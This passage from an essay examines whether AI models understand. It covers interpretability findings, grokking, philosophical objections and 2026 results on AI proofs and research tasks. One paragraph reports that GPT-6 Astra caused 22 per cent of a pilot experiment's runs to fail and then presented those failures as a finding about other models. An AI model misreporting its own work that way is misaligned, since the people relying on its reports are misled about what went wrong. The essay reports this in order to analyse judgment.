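The lowest level is conceptual understanding, in which the model represents different descriptions of a thing with one internal feature. Researchers found such a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to "the colored bridge in SF", mentions of the bridge in other languages, and pictures of it. It reached its highest levels only when the text or image involved that bridge, so it was not simply a feature for bridges or landmarks. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and the model was asked about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge,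 which shows that the feature affected what the model wrote.

The next level is understanding the state of the world, which means connecting features into facts and tracking changes. A model at this level links its feature for Michael Jordan to its feature for basketball players. The Othello network is another example, because it updates its map of the board with every move.

The highest level is principled understanding, in which the model finds a rule that connects many facts. To answer every sum of two numbers from 1 to 100, a model could memorise 10,000 answers or learn to add. Some networks seem to switch from memorising answers to using a rule, a change called grokking. Such a network seems only to memorise its examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to get new ones right. It usually becomes simpler inside at the same time, as one would expect if a short rule had replaced a long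 list.

Cappelen and Dever doubt that we can learn what a model thinks from such discoveries. Suppose researchers find the image that most strongly activates a neuron and decide that it looks like a dog's snout. They supplied the label, and they would need more to show that the neuron represents snouts. The Golden Gate experiment is better evidence, because changing the feature changed what the model wrote about. Whether the feature is *about* the bridge still depends on what gives inner states their meaning.

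They also argue that failing to find a rule inside a system does not show that it isn't following one. After years of having their grammar corrected, a speaker might form sentences using rough shortcuts. Looking inside the speaker's head would reveal only the shortcuts, but the speaker would still be following the rules of grammar. This is a good reason not to treat an unsuccessful search as proof that a model lacks understanding. But the mechanism still matters for predicting where an ability will fail. Unlike a network that has learned to add, one that has memorised answers can't handle sums it has never seen.

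Beckmann and Queloz emphasise that sophisticated mechanisms work alongside the crude ones rather than replacing them. This could explain some of the potemkin results. If a model uses one mechanism to recall the definition of a rhyme scheme and another to complete a poem, it can get the definition right and still complete the poem badly.

### Proofs and judgment in 2026

In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the proof came via Claude and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name had also helped to solve long-open mathematical problems and scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test.

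When a language model proves an open conjecture, this rules out the explanations that make other successes hard to interpret. The model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written, and if a computer checks the steps, success doesn't depend on persuading a human rater. Luck isn't a plausible explanation either, because with ten options at each of 100 steps there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, and very few would be useful. Something in the system must have guided it towards steps that work.

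On the ability view, such proofs show that AI can understand mathematics well enough to solve problems that had defeated human experts. It would be strange to deny that a mathematician who solved the same problems understood the subject. The worry about grounding is also weaker here, because people don't learn what a prime number is by seeing one.

But understanding a subject also involves knowing what matters in it, and in 2026 models were still much worse at that. Anthropic's own assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 in biology, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found the model very good at reviewing literature but a poor judge of what was new and which technical details mattered. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on tasks its own staff do, none met the standard it expects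 of employees.

In an earlier round of Epoch's tests, a model misjudged what mattered. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra allowed them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own mistake had caused them.

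*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a different failure. Researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer questions from two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents' own reviews had found many of the same problems, but the agents added caveats rather than changing direction. The evidence is limited, since there were only two cases and the human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Still, noticing a mistake and leaving it in place is a failure of the ability to correct, much like GPT-4o's with the rhyme.

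Cappelen and Dever warn against concluding that a system has no mind because it performs poorly. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody doubts that they think. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the failed experiment that GPT-6 Astra understands nothing, but the failure is still evidence that it didn't understand that experiment. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better at clearly defined tasks than at tasks that call for judgment. So a model can understand a great deal of mathematics and still be a poor judge of which results deserve attention.

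Even a correct proof of a famous conjecture leaves the question about experience open. A proof checker tests only whether each step follows, so it would accept the same proof from a system that felt a flash of insight and from one that felt nothing. Searle could still object that he could run the program by hand without understanding the proof. A defender of the ability view would reply that the ability belongs to the whole system, and that a feeling of insight is not what makes someone good at proofs. Mathematicians also have that feeling about wrong proofs, so they still need to check them.
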